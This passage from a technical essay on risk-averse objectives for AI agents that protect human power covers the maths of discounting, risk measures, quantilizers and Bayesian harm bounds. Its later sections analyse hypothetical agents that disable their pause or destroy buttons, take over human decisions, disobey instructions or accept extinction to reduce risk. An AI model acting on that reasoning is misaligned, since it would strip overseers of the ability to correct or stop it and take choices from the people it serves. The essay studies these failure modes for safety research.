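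These attitudes can lead to different choices. Suppose people normally have 10 bits of power throughout a century. One policy carries a 1% chance that they have no power for the entire century. Another leaves them without power for exactly one year, after which they recover. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, both policies have an expected total penalty of about 1.097. The agent is indifferent between them because it adds up expected penalties and ignores whether the bad years come together in one lasting loss.

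With a higher ρ, L reflects the difference. At ρ = 2, L is −6.6 for the policy that risks the whole century and −0.3 for the policy with one bad year. This is a strong reason to want ρ above 1 in an objective meant to prevent permanent disempowerment, but only ρ = 1 allows the simple Bellman equation.

Economists have the same difficulty with consumption over a lifetime, because the standard model uses one parameter for both attitudes. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated them in 1989 with a nested formula. For human power, an analogous formula would define the total penalty W by

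W(s) = 2^(−ηP(s)) + γ (E[W(s′)^ρ])^(1/ρ).

This would allow step-by-step planning for any ρ and coincide with the Bellman equation at ρ = 1. For any other ρ, however, the value of a future would depend on when the uncertainty is resolved, which is also a drawback of nested CVaR.

### Futures that end early

Every period adds a positive penalty to the sum in L, so a future can score higher merely because it is shorter. This follows from the axiom that adding a final state with unlimited power changes nothing, which makes a missing period count the same as one in which everyone is all-powerful. The same problem arises when people disappear from the sum in P.

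Suppose again that η = ρ = 1, γ = 0.99 and P is one person's power. If the model ends at once in a state with 0 bits, the only penalty is 1 and L is 0. If the person instead has X bits forever, L is X − 6.64. The agent therefore prefers the immediate end whenever the person would have fewer than 100 options. This threshold is higher for a more patient agent, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 options.

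Ending the model at disempowerment also distorts decisions about risk, because the agent records the penalty for disempowerment once instead of every year. It would then accept a yearly chance of disaster of up to one in 1,220, rather than one in 135,000, to run the system that gives people 12 bits.

The remedy is to model the aftermath. If a state with 0 bits repeats forever, its penalties sum to 100 and L is −6.64, which is lower than for any constant positive level of power. Heitzig and Potham use a state that repeats forever for the agent's destruction in their proof about pause and destroy buttons, and for the coma in their 2025 example. However, their general framework assumes a finite model without cycles, so every future ends and no state can repeat. In such a model, the designer can extend all futures to the same number of steps and carry people's final level of power forward. Extinction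 needs the same treatment as any other permanent loss, even though there is nothing further to simulate.

### The key and the door

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 grid world, a robot learned to fetch a key and let a person through a locked door. To do this, it had to work toward power that the person would gain only several steps later. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal.

Training had two phases, both using tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. The first produced a model of how the person would act for each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned its own policy, with a reward at each step based only on the person's power. Both discount factors were 0.99. The robot chose actions by soft maximization, favoring higher-valued ones more strongly as training went on.

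Heitzig and Potham set η to 1.1. They recommend keeping it close to 1 because a larger η worsens their bound on the error from planning over a shortened future. Their 2025 version required η to be above 1, but the 2026 axioms require only that it be positive. The 2025 objective had no separate ρ, so its effective uncertainty aversion over constant futures was also 1.1. At that level, the original gamble is worth about 6 bits.

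The robot succeeded in all five runs, each with a different random seed, so the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions when the benefit comes only at the end. The runs did not test how the objective handles risk, because no action in the grid risked disempowerment and every run used the same η. A test of caution would need something like a second, shorter route to the goal through a door that might jam permanently.

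## When the agent's model of rare disasters is wrong

A robot can avoid a door that might jam only if its world model includes that possibility. Likewise, an agent's decision about the gamble with human power depends on its model's estimate of the risk. If the true chance of disempowerment is 1% but the model's estimate is 0.01%, an agent with ρ = 1 values the gamble at 11.5 bits instead of 6.6 and takes it.

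| Measure | Agent keeps if the estimated chance is above | Underestimate of a true 1% that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 0.83% | 1.2 times too low |
| CVaR at 1% | 0.17% | 6 times too low |
| Entropic, ρ = 1 | 0.073% | 14 times too low |
| Entropic, ρ = 2 | 0.00009% | 11,000 times too low |

A more cautious measure therefore tolerates larger underestimates, but it makes the agent's choices depend on probabilities that are very hard to check. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 0.073%, the threshold at ρ = 1, an agent needs about 4,100 trials without a disaster. An agent with ρ = 2 needs more than 3.3 million. This agent would also turn down a perfectly safe prize if its model wrongly gave the prize a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

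### Disasters that the model leaves out

No risk measure can correct a model that gives disempowerment a probability of zero. CVaR multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged. In the entropic measure, the opponent would incur an infinite penalty for making disempowerment possible. Even the worst-case measure considers only outcomes that the model allows.

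An agent that estimates probabilities from frequencies can easily assign a rare disaster a probability of zero. If the true chance is 1% per trial, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will include no disaster, and the agent will then treat the gamble as safe.

A designer could add a small chance of disaster to every action, but this only helps if the chance is larger for actions the agent knows less about. Suppose the agent wrongly models the gamble as safe, and the designer adds a 0.1% chance of 0 bits to both actions. With ρ = 1, keeping is then worth 8.98 bits and gambling 9.65, so the agent gambles. If the designer adds the chance only to the gamble, because nobody has tried it before, keeping is worth 10 bits and gambling is still worth 9.65, so the agent doesn't gamble.

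Heitzig and Potham suggest adding one disaster to the agent's model by hand. The agent would have to assume a small probability that it will begin to act at random, or even to minimize human power. This would give it a reason not to make people dependent on it.

### How much data caution requires

Mortensen and Talebi calculate how many samples an agent needs when it applies the entropic measure at every step. They assume a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state, so the agent can observe disasters without causing them. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, and suppose each step yields at most one bit. Their lower bound on the number of samples then grows in proportion to 2^(ρH)/ρ², compared with H³ for an agent that maximizes expected value.

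Doubling the horizon from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the expected-value bound by 8 and the entropic bound at ρ = 1 by 1,024. Raising ρ from 1 to 2 at a horizon of 20 multiplies the entropic bound by about 260,000.

A longer horizon puts more bits at stake. With ρ = 1, each extra bit means that disasters half as probable still matter, so the agent needs about twice as many samples to see one.

The exponent in Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound was twice that of their lower bound, but Bahrami and colleagues report that later work has closed this gap. All these results describe the hardest environments, and an agent that knows something about how its environment works may need far less data. The results also do not apply exactly to Heitzig and Potham's objective, which discounts penalties instead of bits. But that objective gives rare losses the same exponential weight, so it probably has a similar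 problem.

If an agent learns from a fixed set of records, those records may also cover the wrong actions. Bahrami and colleagues' method estimates transition probabilities from the records and lowers the reward of actions that the records cover poorly. The amount of data it needs grows with a coefficient that compares how often the best policy takes each action with how often the records contain it. Actions that the best policy avoids don't affect this coefficient, so the records don't need to include the results of reckless behavior. But the method has no guarantee if the best policy takes an action that the records never contain, and the upper bound on the data needed also grows if the best policy reaches some state only rarely.

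Caution also magnifies errors in human feedback. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that learns what people value by asking them to compare courses of events, when an adversary has reversed some of the answers. CVaR can magnify an error about a bad outcome by a factor of up to 1/α. In the paper's bound on the agent's total performance loss, the part due to reversed answers grows as 1/α, while the main part due to ordinary noise grows as 1/√α. Lowering α from 5% to 1% multiplies the first part by 5 and the second by about 2.2. The paper's algorithm gives less weight to answers on matters where its estimates are still poor. In simulations, it lost less performance than an unweighted version under all four kinds of attack tested.

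### How averaging can hide a dangerous model

An agent may have several models and not know which is right. Suppose it gives 90% weight to a model in which the gamble can't fail and 10% to a model in which the chance of disempowerment is 10%. The overall chance is 1%, as before, but the agent's choice now depends on the order in which it combines the numbers.

| Within each model | Across models | CVaR at 5% | Entropic, ρ = 1 |
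|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all outcomes | Apply the measure once | 9.6 bits, keep | 6.6 bits, keep |
| Average | Risk measure | 10.8 bits, gamble | 11.8 bits, gamble |
| Risk measure | Average | 10.8 bits, gamble | 11.1 bits, gamble |
| Risk measure | Risk measure | 0 bits, keep | 6.6 bits, keep |

If the agent averages within each model first, the dangerous model's 10% chance of total loss is hidden in an average of 10.8 bits. The other model gives 12 bits. Both values are above 10, so the agent gambles however cautious it is across models.

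The entropic measure gives the same value whether the agent pools the outcomes or applies the measure at both levels. This property also makes it time-consistent. Applying CVaR at both levels gives 0 bits, as nested CVaR did when the gamble came with a 10% chance of a warning.

Keeping the models separate also helps the agent decide what to investigate. Suppose a free test would reveal which model is true. An agent with ρ = 1 would gamble only if the safe model were true, a plan worth 11.6 bits, which is 1.6 more than never gambling. An agent that maximizes expected power would gamble under either model, so the test is worth nothing to it. The test is also worth nothing under CVaR at 5%, because the worst 5% of cases would still leave people with 10 bits.

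*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents BROIL, a method for dealing with uncertainty about what people want. BROIL infers many possible reward functions from demonstrations or prior knowledge, calculates a policy's expected return under each, and then maximizes a blend of the mean and the CVaR of these expected returns.

In one experiment, an agent with 2,000 sampled possibilities for the costs decided when to replace parts in an aging machine. It never replaced them when it maximized the mean, but when it maximized the average of the worst 1%, it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two before. In a grid world with one ambiguous demonstration, a version of BROIL that compared each policy with the demonstrator beat both a fully adversarial method and a risk-neutral one on mean return and on CVaR.

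With human power as the objective, the hypotheses could be different lists of possible goals or different values of ζ. BROIL would then protect against choosing the wrong metric, but it would still take the gamble in the example because it averages over chance within each hypothesis. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to the entropic measure, which is easier to optimize because it is differentiable everywhere. This version also averages over chance first, so the agent would still gamble.

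### Pessimism about anything new

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also averages over outcomes within each model, and with only a few models it can accept the gamble. Their safety guarantee depends on a very large collection of models. For any event that has never happened, the collection includes a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two models, so they don't lower the altered model's probability relative to the true one. If the agent's set of plausible models includes the altered model, then any policy that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else, or defers to its mentor if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

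Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause the event is at most

u / (c × w),

where u is the share of belief that the agent leaves out of its plausible set, w is the initial weight of the true model, and c is the weight of the pessimistic copy relative to the truth. If c and w are both 1%, keeping this probability below 5% requires a set that covers 99.9995% of the agent's belief. Letting the mentor act for a long time first can raise w and make this easier.

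This protects people from disasters that nobody has described, which a risk measure applied to a single model cannot do. If the event is taking the gamble for the first time, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take it on its own, however low its estimate of the danger. But the protection ends if the mentor takes the gamble once and wins, as happens in 99% of attempts. The reward then continues, and the agent discards the pessimistic copy. The theorem does not cover the second gamble, which is just as dangerous as the first.

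The agent is also cautious about harmless novelty, such as the first use of a new vaccine. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes. Their agent is a theoretical ideal, because the calculations are intractable unless the collection of models is very simple. The guarantee fails if the true model is missing from the collection.

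In later work, the agent still hands over control, but under different conditions. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its mixture of models. It hands control to a mentor whenever that expected reward falls below a fixed threshold. It also does so at random times, less and less often, to learn from good strategies. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can earn high reward by asking for help even when some mistakes are permanent. Its method avoids the Bayesian calculation that made an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy intractable.

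A capable mentor may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent choose between doing nothing and following a policy that works well on familiar inputs. The agent does nothing when an input looks too unfamiliar. This suits a machine that can safely stop, but it works less well for an agent that people depend on, because doing nothing may then be risky too.

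### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets a limit on the probability of harm instead of comparing average rewards. It considers a set of theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which one, but the highest probability of harm that any theory predicts is at least as high as the correct theory's prediction. One can therefore reject an action if this highest prediction is above the limit. The paper also takes each theory's weight into account, because some theories fit the evidence better than others.

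The simplest rule from Bengio and colleagues selects the model with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. In the example with two models, this product is zero for the safe model and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the dangerous one, so the rule uses the dangerous model's estimate of 10%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would then block the gamble, whereas it would allow the gamble under the pooled estimate of 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the rule eventually stops underestimating the true probability if observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption will usually fail for an agent, because its own actions change what it observes.

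Without the assumption, one bound divides the same product by the initial weight of the true theory and by the chance of error that the designer accepts. If these are 10% and 5%, the bound in the example is 0.01/0.005, or 200%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. A stronger rule computes the ratio of each theory's weight to the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. The bound is then the highest prediction among the theories whose ratio is above a cut-off. For the same 5% chance of error, the cut-off must be below 0.5%. The dangerous model's ratio is well above that, so the bound is 10%.

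Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated choice among ten slot machines that exploded if they paid out too much, which put reward in conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. With a low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high cut-off, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one.

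Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions that each carry an independent 10% risk have about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to keep a guardrail from being far too cautious, how to compute the weights efficiently, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

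### Choosing the most overestimated action

An agent that searches for the best action tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose 100 actions would each leave people with 10 bits, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The highest estimate will average about 12.5 bits, which is 2.5 bits more than the action would leave people with. With a million actions, the highest estimate will average about 14.9 bits.

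Risk measures are open to the same error. Suppose there are 100 gambles, each with a true 1% chance of disempowerment, and the agent has seen 500 simulated trials of each. A particular gamble has only a 0.7% chance of showing no disasters, but there is a 48% chance that at least one of the 100 will show none. An agent with ρ = 1 that relies on these frequencies would reject every gamble with even one observed disaster and take one that happened to show none.

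*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "false treasures" for rewards that exist only in an overconfident model. It traces them to the usual way of training probabilistic models, which is to find a single best fit to the data, and proposes training a network to generate many competing explanations instead. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate world model or list of goals. They are most concerned about the model of human behavior. If it overstates how well people use their options, the agent could overestimate their power.

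The agent can also cause errors by interfering with the measurement. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts only recorded harm. Both theories predict the same observations as long as the recording works, so more data won't teach the agent to care about the harm itself. Their cautious set probably includes both theories if the cut-off is low enough. The agent would then avoid tampering with the records if the correct theory treats tampering as harmful.

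### Soft maximization and quantilization

Soft maximization is meant to limit the harm from such errors, but how much it helps depends on their size. Suppose the agent correctly estimates that each of 999 actions would give people 10 bits, but overrates one more action that would leave them with 0 bits.

A quantilizer handles this case differently. It starts from a base distribution of actions that designers trust, such as the actions people ordinarily take, ranks these actions by estimated value, and picks one at random from the top share q, for example the top 10%. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. In the table, the base distribution gives all 1,000 actions the same probability.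 The strength of soft maximization is the power to which the agent raises the odds between actions.

| Rule | Chance of the harmful action if its estimate is 14 bits | If its estimate is 24 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full maximization | 100% | 100% |
| Soft maximization, strength 1 | 1.6% | 94% |
| Soft maximization, strength 5 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | 10% |

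Soft maximization protects well against a small error in the agent's model but fails against a large one. A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, whatever the agent's estimate, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor proved that no other rule does better if the designer knows nothing about the hidden harm except a limit on its average under the base distribution. The factor 1/q plays the same role as 1/α in CVaR.

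Both rules give up some of the benefit of good estimates. If the unusual action really would give people 14 bits, the quantilizer with q = 10% would still choose it only 1% of the time. Soft maximization also sometimes chooses actions that the agent correctly rates as bad. At strength 1 and ρ = 1, it takes the original gamble about 9% of the time, so if the agent faces that choice 1,000 times, the chance of permanent disempowerment is about 58%.

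Quantilization also gives weaker protection over long plans. If the agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as probable as in the base distribution. Applying the rule once to whole plans limits the factor to 10, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's base distribution would come from and how a designer would estimate its expected error. It also warns that a smaller q can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. Ordinary human actions, an obvious choice for the base distribution, include the business decisions that cause the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. A quantilizer that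 imitates the most profitable of those decisions could speed up that disempowerment.

According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. If its base distribution includes building other AI systems, building a successor that fully maximizes the same flawed score could be among its highest-rated options.

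## How caution can lead an agent to refuse shutdown or take control

An agent with an accurate world model and a cautious objective will decline many gambles with human power. But it can also reduce risk by removing the causes of uncertainty. One cause is people's own decisions, including the decision to switch the agent off.

### When people's choices count as risk

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the agent reasons both to protect people's choices and to restrict them. Being able to choose adds to people's power, but the agent treats their future choices as random. Options that would leave them with different amounts of power therefore add risk, which lowers the certainty equivalent. A choice between two futures that both offer 10 bits of power adds no such risk.

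Suppose people will adopt one of two policies, which would leave them with 8 or 12 bits of power, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent could instead impose a compromise that gives them 10 bits for sure. If the ability to decide counts as one extra bit, letting people decide gives 9 or 13 bits. The expected value is 11 bits, so an agent that maximizes expected power lets them decide. With ρ = 1, the certainty equivalent is 9.91 bits, less than the compromise gives, so a cautious agent imposes the compromise. It would let people decide if the policies were less than 3.8 bits apart.

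Even without caution, an agent that maximizes expected power would prefer to take over the decision if it could impose the better policy, because people would then have 12 bits of power for sure.

Sometimes the agent can reduce uncertainty without taking a choice away. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time. In their formula, asking for one confirmation raises the person's discounted chance of getting the wanted result from 0.89 to 0.96. With a second confirmation, the loss from delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. Other methods are less benign. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to withhold anything people could use to harm themselves unless it believes they most probably won't. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would lead them to coordinate badly.

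### The pause and destroy buttons

Proposition 10 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper concerns an agent that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it reversibly and one that destroys it permanently. A person has y bits of power while the agent is active and x bits while it is not, so the agent's help is worth d = y − x bits. Each enabled button adds one bit because the person can choose whether to use it. At each step, the agent expects the person to want it paused with probability p and destroyed with probability q.

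Heitzig and Potham conclude that the agent will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button enabled, unless p, q or d is too large. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent allows pausing if p is below about 1/11.

That threshold depends on a formula that does not match Heitzig and Potham's objective. Their appendix scores a state with y bits as −y^(−ξη), where ξ is the aversion to inequality and η the aversion to uneven power over time. Their definition of long-term power L implies a score of −2^(−ξηy), which penalizes lost bits far more heavily. The figures that follow come from solving their equations with the exponential score, and they do not report these figures themselves.

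Let a = ξη. Compared with an active agent and no buttons, a working pause button multiplies the penalty at each step by 2^(−a), and a pause multiplies it by a further 2^(ad). The agent leaves the button enabled if the average penalty is lower than without it, which requires

p < (2^a − 1) / (γ(2^(ad) − 1)).

The table gives the highest p at which the agent allows pausing when γ = 0.99.

| a = ξη | Pausing costs 2 bits | Pausing costs 5 bits | Pausing costs 10 bits |
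|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 51% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 34% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

With a = 1 and a loss of 10 bits, the threshold is about one in 1,000 instead of one in 11. If each step is a day, the agent accepts being paused for about one day in three years. The one-in-11 threshold is close to that of an agent with almost no aversion to uneven power. Treating 100 and 90 as numbers of options would not give that threshold either, because pausing would then lose only 0.15 bits, and the agent always allows pausing when the loss is less than the one bit that the button adds.

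A more helpful agent therefore has a stronger reason to resist pausing. Once it has disabled the pause button, it also has less reason to make people independent of its help, because it no longer expects pauses to interrupt that help. To make the agent accept a 10% chance of a 10-bit loss with a = 1, a designer would have to value the button at 6.7 bits, as if it offered a sure choice among about 100 options.

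The proof assumes that ρ = 1 and that the agent always picks the highest-scoring policy. Soft maximization helps a little. With a = 1, p = 1% and a loss of 10 bits, an agent that used soft maximization with a strength of 1 to choose between the two lasting policies would leave the button enabled about 15% of the time.

Other risk measures show a similar pattern. Suppose the agent decides once whether to enable a button that adds one bit but may lead to a loss of 10 bits.

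| Measure | Highest chance of a pause that the agent allows | Original gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10% | Gamble |
| VaR at 5% | 5% | Gamble |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.5% | Keep |
| Entropic, ρ = 1 | 0.1% | Keep |
| Worst case | None | Keep |

The risk measures that lead an agent to decline the gamble also make it less willing to be paused. A designer who makes an agent more cautious to prevent human disempowerment may therefore also make it harder to interrupt.

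The agent is less willing to leave the destroy button enabled. With a = 1, d = 10 and very rare pauses, it does so only if the chance of a press is below about one in 400,000 per step. An agent that added up discounted bits would leave it enabled up to a chance of about one in 1,100 per step.

This could change if the agent expects to become corrupted at some small rate, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. Suppose there is only a destroy button, and the agent assumes a one-in-a-million chance per step of becoming corrupted. Once corrupted, it would permanently leave people with 10 bits less than they would have without it, unless they destroyed it at once. The agent then accepts up to a roughly one in 900 chance of a press, instead of one in 200,000. This works only if the corrupted agent cannot disable the button.

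### When a shutdown carries information

In Proposition 10, the person is equally likely to press a button whatever the agent is doing. The agent therefore learns nothing from a press about whether it is causing harm, and stopping can only deprive people of its help.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot tries to do what the human values but does not know exactly what that is. If the human is likely to stop only harmful actions, the robot has a reason to wait. A robot that is certain of its action's value gains nothing by waiting.

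Caution strengthens the case for waiting when people can recognize danger. Suppose people can tell whether the original gamble will fail, and would stop the agent if so, keeping their 10 bits. An agent that maximizes expected power values waiting for their decision at 11.98 bits, only slightly more than the 11.88 bits for gambling without them. A cautious agent with ρ = 1 values waiting at 11.96 bits and gambling without them at 6.61. If people misjudged the gamble 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 9.6 bits to the cautious agent, which is still better than gambling without them but worse than keeping the sure 10.

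This benefit depends on what the agent and the human each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent may have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. The agent can always defer to a perfectly rational human who knows everything, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself. The paper also finds that simple attempts to encourage deference can reduce it when information is incomplete. A highly capable agent will often know things its overseers do not, so it may expect them to stop it for reasons it considers mistaken.

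### Taking control to prevent a catastrophe

Forethought examines whether risk aversion about resources could itself motivate an AI takeover. In its example, an AI wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. The AI has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a coefficient of 0.01 per paperclip, so it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

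This AI has a 50% chance of taking over if it rebels. If it cooperates, it has a 51% chance of a payment worth 394 blue paperclips. A catastrophe with 2,000 red paperclips also has an independent 20% chance of happening, but a successful takeover would prevent it. Rebelling therefore halves the chance of catastrophe to 10%, which seems like a reason to rebel.

Forethought shows that the AI still cooperates, because a payment would soften the catastrophe. With exponential utility, a payment of 394 blue paperclips removes about 98% of the catastrophe's penalty. If the AI cooperates, there is a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without payment and a 10.2% chance of one with payment. Together, these carry the same penalty as a 9.998% chance of a catastrophe without payment, slightly less than the 10% chance if the AI rebels.

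The reply does not work well for an agent that values only human power. Such an agent can use money only to give people more options. To reproduce the example with ρ = 1, the payment would have to give disempowered people 5.7 more bits of power, or about 51 times as many options. A few hundred dollars could not do this for a whole population. If people could recover that much power, the disempowerment would not be total and permanent.

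Without such a remedy, a cautious agent may take control from people. Suppose people have 10 bits of power but face a 1% chance of permanently falling to 0 from an outside danger such as a war. The agent could reduce this chance to 0.01% by taking over some of their decisions, which would leave them with 8 bits. Expected power would fall from 9.9 bits to 8.0, so an agent that maximizes it would leave people in charge. With ρ = 1, the certainty equivalent would rise from 6.5 bits to 8.0, so the cautious agent would take over. It would do so whenever the chance of this loss was above about 0.3%, while the agent that maximizes expected power would do so only above 20%.

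The 2-bit loss from control may even be an overestimate. Heitzig and Potham's metric ignores power that an agent holds but doesn't use, so an agent that vetoed only the most dangerous decisions might leave people with almost 10 bits by its own measure. People would still be under the kind of domination that Bales describes.

Caution discourages takeovers that might go wrong. In the example, the agent with ρ = 1 would leave people in charge if the total chance of disempowerment after an attempt, including from a disastrous failure, were above about 0.7%. This restrains a weak agent much more than one that can take control reliably. People could also remove the incentive to take over by reducing the outside danger to below 0.3% with the agent's help. For an agent that values human power, this would serve the same purpose as payment in Forethought's example.

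### Disobedience and fates worse than extinction

Forethought also considers an AI with CARA preferences that cares only about human welfare. The AI might refuse people's instruction to do something that would almost certainly make them much better off but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out futures worse than extinction.

Payment again helps, because the AI could spend it on softening a catastrophe. If the AI has a 50% chance of receiving and spending its payment in a catastrophe, it will follow an instruction that doubles the risk. With a 90% chance, it will accept a tenfold increase. It will accept a thousandfold increase only with a 99.9% chance, and an instruction could easily raise the risk that much if the risk was tiny to begin with. Forethought therefore regards the problem as only partly solved.

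The paper advises against combining constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with unconstrained welfare maximization. Any interest a risk-averse AI has in people's welfare should be subject to rules, laws and instructions. An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions within limits would see serious disobedience as the catastrophe to avoid, so caution would make it more obedient.

Heitzig and Potham's objective comes close to the combination Forethought warns against, because it has the same exponential form as CARA and the agent has no separate duty to obey. They argue that the objective itself leads the agent to accept human correction, so this acceptance does not have to be imposed. The recalculated pause threshold weakens that argument considerably.

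One problem is that an agent with ρ = 1 would disobey if people told it to take the original gamble. It would be more willing if there were a reliable way to reverse disasters. For example, if people could get their 10 bits back after 90% of failures, the agent would accept a failure chance of up to one in 137, instead of one in 1,365.

The extinction argument is weaker for power than for welfare, because it requires an outcome that scores below extinction. Welfare can be negative, but in the full version of Heitzig and Potham's metric, no living person has less than 0 bits. If the dead are still counted at 0 bits, the agent cannot raise the score by causing extinction.

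That protection depends on details of the metric. Without the floor at zero, a person whose fate is a lottery among 1,024 outcomes has −10 bits. An agent with ρ = 1 would then prefer certain extinction to a future in which people have 10 bits but face a 0.1% chance of −10. Extinction could also score well if the sum left out the dead or the model ended when they died. A designer who combines this metric with strong caution must therefore score death correctly.

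### Taking control to make the future predictable

Cooperation may also have uncertain results. Forethought imagines an AI that spends its pay on making paperclips. The spending slightly changes where people go and when they have children, so different people are born, and they make different decisions about paperclip production. Over time, these effects could be large and unpredictable. An AI that controlled the world would be less exposed to them, which gives a risk-averse AI another reason to rebel.

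Forethought calculates that this reason adds very little to the payment required. In an example where a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, the required payment rises from 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18, however large the uncertainty. The uncertainty multiplies the penalties for failed takeover, paid cooperation and unpaid cooperation by the same factor. A takeover fails 50% of the time and cooperation goes unpaid 49% of the time, so a large enough payment makes cooperation better at any level of uncertainty.

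For an agent that values human power, much of the uncertainty comes from people, and the agent gets nothing in return for bearing it. Suppose human power is equally likely to end up at 7 or 13 bits if people stay in charge. The expected value is 10 bits, but with ρ = 1 the certainty equivalent is just under 8. The agent would therefore take control if it could then guarantee people 8 bits. If a failed attempt left people no worse off, it would try even with a small chance of success.

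The harm from a failed attempt can still deter it. If failure would cost people c bits, no amount of uncertainty about their future justifies an attempt unless the chance of success is above

1 − 2^(−ρc).

With ρ = 1, the threshold is 50% if people lose 1 bit when the agent fails and 87.5% if they lose 3 bits. More caution raises the threshold, but an agent that is almost certain to succeed can still exceed it.

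### Power-seeking under other decision rules

Many arguments about power-seeking assume that an agent maximizes expected reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a much weaker assumption is enough, so an agent with a different decision rule may still seek power.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" calls a decision rule retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In its Pac-Man example, going left leads to death, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple, whichever the player prefers. Suppose the parameters are the utilities of these three outcomes, which are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so a utility maximizer survives in the other four. In general, if every parameter setting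 that favors one set of outcomes can be rearranged in n distinct ways that favor another set, at least n times as many settings favor the second set.

The result also covers rules that do not maximize anything, including choosing at random. It does not cover a rule that always picks the same outcome regardless of its parameters. In the Pac-Man example, the result applies to every risk measure discussed so far. The risk measure of a sure outcome is that outcome's value, so cautious and bold agents make the same choice.

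Caution changes the agent's choice only when the agent cannot control what happens after it survives. Suppose going right leads to the cherry or the apple by a coin toss. An agent that judges by the worst case goes right only if it ranks death as the worst of the three outcomes. This is true in two of the six possible preference orders, so the agent chooses death in the other four. A very cautious agent with little control over its future may therefore accept shutdown more readily than a bold one.

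In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that power-seeking theorems provide little support for predictions of human disempowerment. One objection is that they count all possible goals, regardless of which ones designers would choose. Most rearrangements of a moral person's values would favor harming an old lady over helping her, but that is no reason to expect a moral person to harm her.

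Another objection is to how the theorems represent shutdown. In an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, shutdown is a single state with no further options, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions then favor entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would recognize that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to its behavior. Otherwise, designers could keep the agent harmless by offering it Dreamland.

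Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that advanced reinforcement learning would train power-seeking agents for most reward settings. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond their formal results. The objection seems right, and it also limits what retargetability implies about an objective based on human power, which is one particular setting that a designer has chosen. But it does not affect the pause-button result, which follows from the objective itself, not from counting possible goals. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and this does apply to the pause-button result. An agent that disables its pause button has removed an important human choice, but it may not take any more power from humans.

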